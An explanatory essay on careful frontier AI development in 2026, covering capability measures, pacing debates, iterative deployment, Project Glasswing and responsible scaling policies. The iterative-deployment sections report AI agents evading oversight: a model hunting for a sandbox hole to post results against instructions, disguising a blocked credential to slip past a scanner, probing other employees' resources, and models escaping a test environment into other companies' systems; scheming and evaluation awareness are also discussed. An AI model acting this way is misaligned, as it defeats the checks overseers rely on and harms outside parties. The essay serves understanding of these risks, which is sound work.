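# Careful development of advanced AI: what it could mean, and how to judge whether a precaution works

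## What careful development has to achieve

Careful development of advanced AI means building more capable AI systems while keeping the risk of serious harm acceptably low. The debate is mainly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The leading developers are Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. Each trains large models first on text and code, then on tasks whose results it can score. These systems can write software, prove theorems and act as agents, carrying out long series of steps on a computer with little supervision.

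Hardly anyone argues for building advanced AI carelessly, but people disagree about which precautions the work requires. A precaution is any measure people take to make a harmful outcome less likely or less severe, from a safety test to a halt in development. Judging between proposed precautions requires some idea of the harms in question, how fast the technology is moving, and how precautions work.

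### The harms at stake

Misuse is the more familiar danger. The system does what its user asks, but the user intends harm, as when a criminal has a model write attack software or a group gets its help making a biological weapon.

Alignment is the separate problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. It is hard partly because training rewards what a developer can score, so a model may learn to score well without serving the purpose behind the score. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes this tendency in current frontier models and cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

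Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. If operators can still switch off a misaligned system, it is a defective product, but they have not lost control of it. People could lose control if a system copied itself to computers that its developer does not run, or if it operated so much of an economy that turning it off would do too much damage.

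Developers can repair many AI harms afterward. If a model gives bad tax advice, the company can correct the model and compensate the customer. Other harms cannot be undone. Nobody can bring back the victims of an engineered epidemic. A model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, are a file, and once thieves have copied it, the developer cannot recall every copy. Loss of control may be permanent because people would have lost the means to correct it.

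Irreversible harm also limits how people can learn. Engineers made aircraft safer largely by studying crashes, but that method works only if someone can still apply the lessons afterward. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, argues that waiting until scientists understand AI risks rigorously could mean waiting until the risk of catastrophe is already too high. He grants that it is unclear how to regulate well without that understanding. On its own, his argument would also justify acting against any danger someone can describe, so it needs some account of how near the dangerous capabilities are.

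### How capable AI is in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they need. It runs each AI agent on the same tasks several times. It then fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length:

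probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. For an agent with a horizon of eight hours and a β of 1, the curve gives an 80% chance of success on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour one.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains common mistakes in interpreting the measure. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also does not mean that the agent can do any job that takes a person two hours. The human testers came to each task with little background, as a new hire would, and the tasks had clear results that a computer could check. Even on these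 tasks, success is uneven. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the growth in horizons from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. By May the test was nearly too easy for the best models, and METR marked scores above 16 hours as unreliable. METR then built longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used these tasks and reported in November that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours. It also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year.

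METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than its estimate of any single model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

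A larger concern is that success on checkable tasks may not carry over to work that calls for judgment. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the strongest from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

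AI research is the kind of work that matters most for careful development, because an AI system that speeds it up leaves less time for every precaution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed on their own an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users.

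By METR's 50% standard, those numbers suggest a horizon of at most a few hours on OpenAI's own research, far below 27 hours. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts built on METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in real workplaces. He is right about anyone who thinks the 27-hour figure describes unsupervised work in a laboratory. His argument is less convincing as evidence that AI is improving slowly, because OpenAI's success rates at least doubled in seven months.

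How much all this speeds up research is harder to establish. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them about 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment is a strength, but the experiment covered only one task and compared two AI models rather than work done with and without AI.

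METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying the company's overall rate of progress. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on easily measured tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. According to Anthropic's figures, by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from end to end under human supervision.

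The "RSI" in that title stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term only for a system that designs its own successor without human intervention. Anthropic has not reached that point, since its researchers still direct the work.

The twofold figure is uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. The philosopher Toby Ord reads the published test scores as showing a speed-up of only 1.4 times, because one model came from a much bigger training run, and bigger runs usually bring a one-off jump. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a similar metric, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. Progress that used to take two years would take about 17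 months at Ord's figure, 12 at METR's central estimate and eight at the upper end of METR's range. The range still matters for planning, because a year-long safety review fits into 17 months but not eight.

### How a precaution can help

A precaution can make a harm less likely, make it less severe, or gain time for other measures to work. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons makes misuse less likely. Monitoring that cuts off an agent minutes after it enters a system without permission limits the damage, though it doesn't prevent the intrusion. Holding back a model that is skilled at finding security flaws gives software makers time to fix those flaws.

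For ordinary harms, halving the likelihood reduces the expected loss as much as halving the severity. If an attack has a 4% chance of happening and would kill 1,000 people, the expected loss is 40 lives, and halving either the chance or the death toll brings it to 20. This doesn't work for permanent loss of control, because a milder version may not exist. Limiting damage still helps indirectly, because stopping an escaped agent early makes a small incident less likely to become irreversible.

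Delaying frontier development lowers risk only if something else improves in the meantime, such as alignment methods or the security of the computers that hold the weights. At the November doubling rate, horizons grow a little more than threefold in six months, so a six-month delay would postpone a considerable change. How much a precaution helps also depends on what would have happened without it. The difference in risk between the two cases is called counterfactual risk reduction.

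### Four questions that divide the proposals

People can agree on all of this and still mean incompatible policies by "careful", because they answer four practical questions differently.

Restraint can be constant, or it can be triggered by, for example, a test score, an incident or a forecast. A trigger's usefulness is limited by how well it is measured and by what the developer does when it is reached. Anthropic chose as its trigger the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and planned to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by then. In August the company put its acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR later calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, and the company has since said, in a filing for its stock market flotation, that it has passed the threshold. Rodriguez notes that the company had not said what it would do about this.

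Rules for careful development differ in who carries the burden of proof. A developer may be allowed to continue unless someone shows that its system is dangerous, or it may have to wait until it has shown that the system is safe. Both rules tend to give the same result when the evidence is good, but when it is poor, as much of the evidence on Anthropic's speed-up is, the side with the burden of proof will usually lose.

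People might spend the time gained on alignment research, security, writing laws, or letting the public adapt. OpenAI reports that its documented effort on safety and alignment, measured in working weeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026. AI could do part of that work. But if alignment research depends on the kind of judgment that METR's staff found missing in AI-designed evaluations, AI will speed it up less than it speeds up coding, and extra calendar time will matter more.

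Finally, the effect of holding back depends on whether rivals do the same. A developer that holds back alone may lose its lead to a less careful one, and the danger would then come from that developer. If rivals also hold back, everyone gains time.

Four main answers have come out of this debate:

- Learn step by step: release systems in small increments of capability and use what each release teaches to make the next one safer.
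- Meet conditions first: settle in advance what evidence and protections a system needs, and do not go on without them.
- Slow down: keep developing, but hold gains in capability to a pace that safety work can match.
- Stop: halt development until alignment and security are in a much better state, as Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, has urged according to thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

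### What "slow" meant in September 2026

Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the leaders of four companies endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Elon Musk of SpaceX wrote that Amodei was right, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing was needed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Berkowitz wondered whether they agreed on what "slow" meant, and their statements suggest that they did not.

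Altman was explicit that pacing does not mean stopping. He said progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be", as quoted in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), but nobody can observe how fast it otherwise could be. A company whose progress has doubled in speed could slow down by a third and still advance a third faster than before the doubling. Altman also described the slowdown as a downside of other precautions, such as monitoring and safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use). Amodei saw the speed itself as the problem because he thought AI was advancing too quickly for researchers to keep building it safely.

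They also differed on the trigger. Amodei pointed to early self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in, warning signs that had already appeared. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote of working towards international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, which leaves the trigger to be decided later.

There was more agreement on proof, since both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Hassabis favoured an industry-wide standards body to develop tests. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, objected that a handful of companies working in private would not solve AI safety, as The Indian Express reports in its survey of the reactions.

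They disagreed most about how to deal with rivals. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers so that companies could coordinate, while Altman saw no need to wait for an exemption or for legislation. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, said that companies worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposed coordination a cartel, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

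Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over Chinese developers, or the Chinese projects will pull ahead. The length of Christiano's pause depends instead on the state of alignment and security. If the American lead ran out before that work was finished, the companies would speed up again under Amodei's proposal but keep waiting under Christiano's.

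## Learning from one step before taking the next

Amodei's slowdown and Christiano's pause would both hold back AI development until safety work catches up. With iterative deployment, developers keep building AI and learn from each release. A developer releases a system to a limited group, watches for failures and fixes the ones it finds. It then gives the system to more people or builds a more capable one, and repeats the process.

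The method works because real use reveals problems that tests miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000. A developer that tests it for 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of seeing the problem. Over 100,000 sessions of real use, the problem will almost certainly appear, probably around ten times. Users also bring tasks that no tester thought of. But the developer learns about these problems only when they happen, so the method suits failures that people can survive and fix.

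### OpenAI's argument and how its practice has changed

OpenAI made its main case for the approach in a 2023 statement about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan the whole course in advance. By using weaker systems first, developers could avoid having only one chance to get a dangerous system right. A gradual transition would also give governments and the public time to see what AI can do and decide how to regulate it.

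The company attached two conditions to its plans for continuous deployment. It would change those plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example because releases were helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race. It also wanted safety to progress faster relative to capability. It gave no measure for either condition, so an outsider could not have told whether they still held.

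In 2019 OpenAI at first published only a smaller version of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because it feared people would use the full version to produce deceptive or abusive material in bulk. The Decoder reports that OpenAI now regards this caution as excessive and attributes it to expecting AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, replied that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment. He has a point, because although the full model turned out to be fairly harmless, OpenAI could not be sure of that when it chose to go slowly.

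OpenAI has become more careful about who uses its most capable systems first. The 2023 statement favoured wide use, which the public needs to adapt, but a developer can often find dangerous failures by having its own staff use a system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case, in which employees had limited access to a model that could work unaided for very long periods.

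Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, but the new model kept trying. In one test, which involved training a small language model, OpenAI told the new model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, although the task's public instructions said to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a hole in the sandbox, found one and posted the results on GitHub. In another test, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked a login credential it was using, it split the credential into two disguised pieces and put them back together as its program ran.

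OpenAI's usual tests had missed this behaviour. The company paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because each step in the credential case might have looked acceptable alone. It then re-ran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including an attempt to log in to other employees' computing resources without good reason. OpenAI restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

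The loop worked roughly as intended here, but the re-run covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026. The next day, as Anthropic later recounted, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, in which several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. That happened in testing rather than in everyday internal use, so it doesn't contradict OpenAI's account. But it was the same kind of failure, with models getting out of their sandbox, and this time it harmed another company.

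### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's release of its Mythos models is the most fully documented example of learning from one step before taking the next. On 7 April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic limited access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before other developers produced similar models. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

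The first users of Mythos Preview were inside Anthropic. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a research organisation, notes in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before letting the model work more widely as an agent on the company's systems. According to Anthropic, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. The riskiest step for loss of control may therefore come before any outside release.

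By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the company's first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model two versions before. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, examined 1,752 apparent flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. They confirmed that 91% were genuine and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

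The partners also learned that fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. Maintainers of open-source projects had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. A restricted release gives defenders a head start only if they can use the time, and here they were limited by the number of people available to write repairs.

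Restricting access also proved difficult. Fortune (2026) reported in April, citing Bloomberg, that an unauthorised group had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group had not used the model for attacks, but a criminal group with the same access might have, and Anthropic would have had no more warning than it did in this case.

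On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale and described the model's safeguards as strong enough.

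Nobody builds and tests such safeguards in a week, so the work must have been well advanced. Anthropic later said it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers on the problem in the month before launch. But the product went on sale only seven days after customers and governments heard that adequate safeguards did not exist. Axios observed in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the move from a handful of users to the public took less than three months.

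The June model came in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users, had some of its safeguards removed. Claude Fable 5, for everyone else, came with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when a classifier detects a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival system. Anthropic set the classifiers to also block many harmless requests, so that an attacker who got past them would usually reach only harmless material. The classifiers activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks.

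Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, getting it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as the commerce secretary confirmed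 (Fortune, 2026), and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Wide use thus exposed a gap within days, though it seems to have been a small one. Anthropic had an interest in calling it small, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. The company could withdraw the model only because customers used it through services that Anthropic or its partners ran.

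The dispute also showed that developers and officials had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a minor one. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily others can find them.

By 1 September, Anthropic had moved on to its next round of releases. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the company released Fable 5.1 generally with adjusted safeguards but kept Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners. In October, Anthropic set up three levels of access for security professionals.

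### What failures can teach

A developer can learn from a failure only if someone notices it. In response to OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched records of its own cybersecurity tests and found that Claude had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. A partner that built the tests had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. In a larger search, Claude then reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out. This search confirmed four incidents and found no others as severe.

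Nobody noticed these incidents when they happened, and Anthropic went looking only because a competitor had reported something similar. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributes them to poor operational security and to faults in the model, including motivated reasoning. Claude had not tried to hide what it did, and a model that tried to would be much harder to catch, especially if it could tell when its developer was probably testing it (evaluation awareness).

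Early failures also have to be small. Fable 5's failure and the unwanted GitHub post were both small, although other participants had copied the model's method before OpenAI took the post down. A developer can keep failures small by limiting who uses a system and what it can reach, but the developer will then see fewer failures. In the earlier example of a fault that occurs in one session out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions will probably not show it, and the developer may take that as a reason to expand. Some faults, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, may be too harmful to allow even once.

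The harder requirement is that one system's failures resemble the next one's. OpenAI's older controls, which judged one action at a time, had worked well enough with models that stopped when blocked. That experience was a poor guide to a model that would spend an hour looking for a way around the block. Large gaps between releases make such surprises more likely. Anthropic's June and September releases were 12 weeks apart, and at the rate of METR's November trend, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by about 70% in that time.

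At some point the resemblance between weaker and stronger systems may break down completely. An AI system that cannot escape its developer's control has reason to behave well whatever its aims, because misbehaviour would lead to correction. A system that could escape may not have that reason, and nobody can safely test what it would do. Evidence from weaker systems is still useful, but somebody has to judge how far it applies.

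### Using AI to align stronger AI

Bootstrapped alignment is the main plan for crossing that gap. Developers would use current AI systems to help make the next, stronger ones safe, in roughly these steps:

1. They build a system that can do useful alignment research but is too weak to escape their control.
2. It runs experiments, looks for dangerous behaviour in other models and studies how they work inside, while people check the results.
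3. The developers use those results to train and monitor a more capable system.
4. Before running the new system, they decide whether they have good enough evidence that it is safe. If they do, it takes over the research and the cycle repeats. If they don't, they wait.

OpenAI already outlined this approach in its 2023 statement. In the short term, AI would help people evaluate and monitor complex systems, and later it would help come up with new alignment techniques.

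The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out in more detail what the plan needs. He focuses on the milestone of building an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, which he calls an "alignment MVP", after the business term "minimum viable product". He argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence could do that research safely. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and have its help with the rest. An alignment MVP may also be the only one of the two that people can build on their own.

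Automating alignment research depends heavily on whether people can tell good research from bad. Some research produces a measurement, such as how often a model cheats on coding tasks. Other work resembles ordinary experimental science, in which researchers argue about what a result means but can test their interpretations with further experiments. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both kinds, but he is more worried about conceptual research, such as working out how a future system might become dangerous or whether an overall argument for its safety is sound. People can assess that work only by thinking and arguing about it, which often fails to settle disagreements in fields like philosophy and politics.

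He therefore suggests automating the experimental work first and using much of it to find better ways of checking the rest. AI researchers could test, for example, whether watching AI systems debate a difficult argument helps people judge it more accurately. They could also study whether a model that works honestly on tasks people can check still does so on tasks they can't.

All of this would be harder if the AI were scheming, which means pursuing power while hiding its aims. Such an AI might sabotage research or hold back its best work. Developers could use AI without long-term goals of its own, or find ways to detect and prevent scheming. As a last resort, they could use work from an AI that may be scheming, but only work that they can check thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this option frightening and thinks it should be temporary at most.

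Even an AI that does excellent research needs enough time and computing power to do it. Carlsmith therefore still considers it extremely important to hold back capability, so his version of bootstrapping complements slowing down. He thinks developers have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely.

METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, which supports his concern about conceptual work. Designing an evaluation is partly conceptual because someone has to decide which behaviour would be a warning sign.

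Some people think much less might be enough. Developers could train AI systems to argue that other models are dangerous, attack their own models to bring out bad behaviour, and train models on their internal states as well as their answers. Each method would have flaws, but AI of roughly human ability may not be very hard to align. If most of the first such systems are aligned, they can help people secure computers, enforce standards and contain the ones that aren't. Proponents of this view claim only that a good outcome is possible with imperfect measures and some luck, so every improvement helps.

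Luck may still be enough, but this argument was stronger a few years ago, when developers trained models mainly to predict human writing. That kind of training gives a model little to gain by deceiving anyone. Developers now rely much more on rewarding models for completing tasks, and one would expect that to produce results like a model disguising a credential to get past a scanner.

### Relying on an untried method

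The most general objection to bootstrapping is that it applies an untried technique to a problem of unknown difficulty. Developers plan to hand alignment to AI because they doubt they can solve it themselves in time, so they know the problem is hard but not how hard. People tend to be too optimistic about problems they don't understand and methods they haven't tried. When a mistake could be permanent, a critic can reject the plan without first showing exactly how it would fail.

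A company might answer that if it held back, rivals with worse plans would go ahead. If so, bootstrapping would be the least bad option, but it would still be unsafe. A company that believes this ought to say plainly that its plan is dangerous and that it would prefer a joint halt. If it sounds confident instead, governments and competitors have less reason to agree to a halt. The September statements in favour of pacing partly did this, though Altman's ruled out stopping.

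Carlsmith's work suggests that developers can build trust in the method gradually by first trying it on experiments whose results they can check. Failures there would be evidence for slowing down. He also points out that few people find it strange to expect AI to take over capability research. The alternatives have weaknesses too, since a long global pause may be impossible to achieve and nobody can count on alignment being easy.

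This answers the objection for today's research, because if a current model proposes a bad alignment technique, people can test it and discard it. The objection still applies to a developer that builds the next system on the assumption that the research will be ready in time, so the safety of bootstrapping depends on the developer's willingness to wait if the research isn't ready.

### Whether a company could stop

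Waiting is an organisational problem as much as a technical one. Before each new system is run, someone has to ask whether it is safe, and the organisation has to be willing to wait if the answer is no. The evidence will often be unclear, such as a few odd transcripts or a test result with two possible explanations, and the people who notice it may have spent months on the project it threatens.

A pause is hard to manage even when everyone agrees on the danger. Teams with nothing to do may go back to improving the model, or worry about their jobs and press for a restart. Researchers who disagree with the pause can take what they know to a less careful competitor. Staff will look for ways around safety procedures they think are pointless, so the procedures have to make sense to them. Product teams and teams training larger models also have to accept the plan, or they will keep working while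 the safety team waits. A company cannot create these habits in the week it needs them, because they take years of attention from its leaders, who can give that much attention to only a few things.

The events of 2026 are mildly encouraging on this point. OpenAI paused a model based on its own observations, though only a limited group of employees was using the model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale for the two months before Fable 5, which presumably cost it revenue, but the danger was unusually clear because the model had already found thousands of serious flaws.

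The suspension of Fable 5 came closest to the difficult case, in which the product is popular and the evidence is ambiguous, but the government made that decision. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It was probably right about that jailbreak. But a company that loses money every day of a pause can usually find a reasonable argument for ending it. Outside assessors with lasting access to the company could help judge such arguments, and a threshold commitment would settle part of the question before money is at stake.

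## Setting conditions that must be met before going on

A threshold commitment is a promise that a developer makes in advance: if a model reaches a stated level of capability, the developer will take stated measures or stop. A complete commitment has four parts:

- The capability that triggers it, such as being able to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon.
- The test that detects the capability, for example a trial comparing how far novices get with the model and without it.
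- The safeguard the developer must then have, such as classifiers that block weapons questions and security that keeps thieves away from the weights.
- What happens if the safeguard isn't ready. The developer might withhold the model, stop training it, or merely publish an explanation.

The last part is the easiest for companies to leave vague, although it costs them money. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that developers be prepared to pause development or deployment if the promised measures are not in place. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a feature that companies' policies share, though the details differ.

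OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. The company does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that on 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards, so even the highest threshold was a condition for going on rather than a ban.

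### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR had helped develop the idea. A participant in that work recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one aim was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because a missing safeguard would delay the next model.

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It defined ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for the next level of danger, and promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It also promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

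Anthropic kept that central promise when it revised the policy in October 2024, but it changed the tests. It moved from testing models every three months to every six, because the shorter interval had led teams to rush. It also dropped the requirement to use tests fixed in advance, which might miss new risks, and required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This put more of the burden on showing safety but gave outsiders less to check. The revision also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists small breaches from the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.

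In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew the promise about ASL-4, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Two months later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not met the original condition. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current policy did not include the detailed warning-sign tests Anthropic had first promised.

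About a week before that release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. The company reasoned that the danger came from many people getting an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more persuasive if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

None of these changes altered the main rule. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still let a model go ahead only if it was far enough from the thresholds or the company had put the required safeguards in place. The full rewrite that Anthropic (2026) announced in February 2026 did change the rule. The company now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its strictest conditions are among its recommendations for the industry,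 and it says it cannot commit to following them alone.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July and the newest version as far as the record shows, explains why Anthropic loosened the promise. A developer that paused alone would lose ground to less careful rivals and lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, but it made the change because it expected the situation to arise.

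What remains of the promise to delay depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors:

| What Anthropic can establish | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own protections are at least as good |
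| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to. The commitment is therefore weakest in this kind of race, and worry about such races is why Anthropic rewrote it.

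Other promises became stricter. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering important internal models as well as those on sale. If it justifies going ahead mainly by citing the risk other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve. An April revision lets the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. Anthropic also publishes goals for its safety work and grades itself against them, but does not treat them as hard commitments.

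In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the added transparency but noted that it still relies largely on self-reporting. They thought honesty about constraints was better than promises a company would not keep, but worried that competitors would use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both points seem right. A promise that everyone expects a company to break gives no protection, but a company that can go ahead without its safeguards has less reason to get them ready on time.

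Google DeepMind reached a similar position earlier. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks and automated AI research, and uses early-warning tests to alert staff before a model reaches them. Since 2025 the company has presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole field, and has said that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do. It requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached a critical level for misuse, and in September 2025 it extended such reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research.

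### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic has had the most trouble defining the threshold for automated research. A model reaches it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company also reaches it if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

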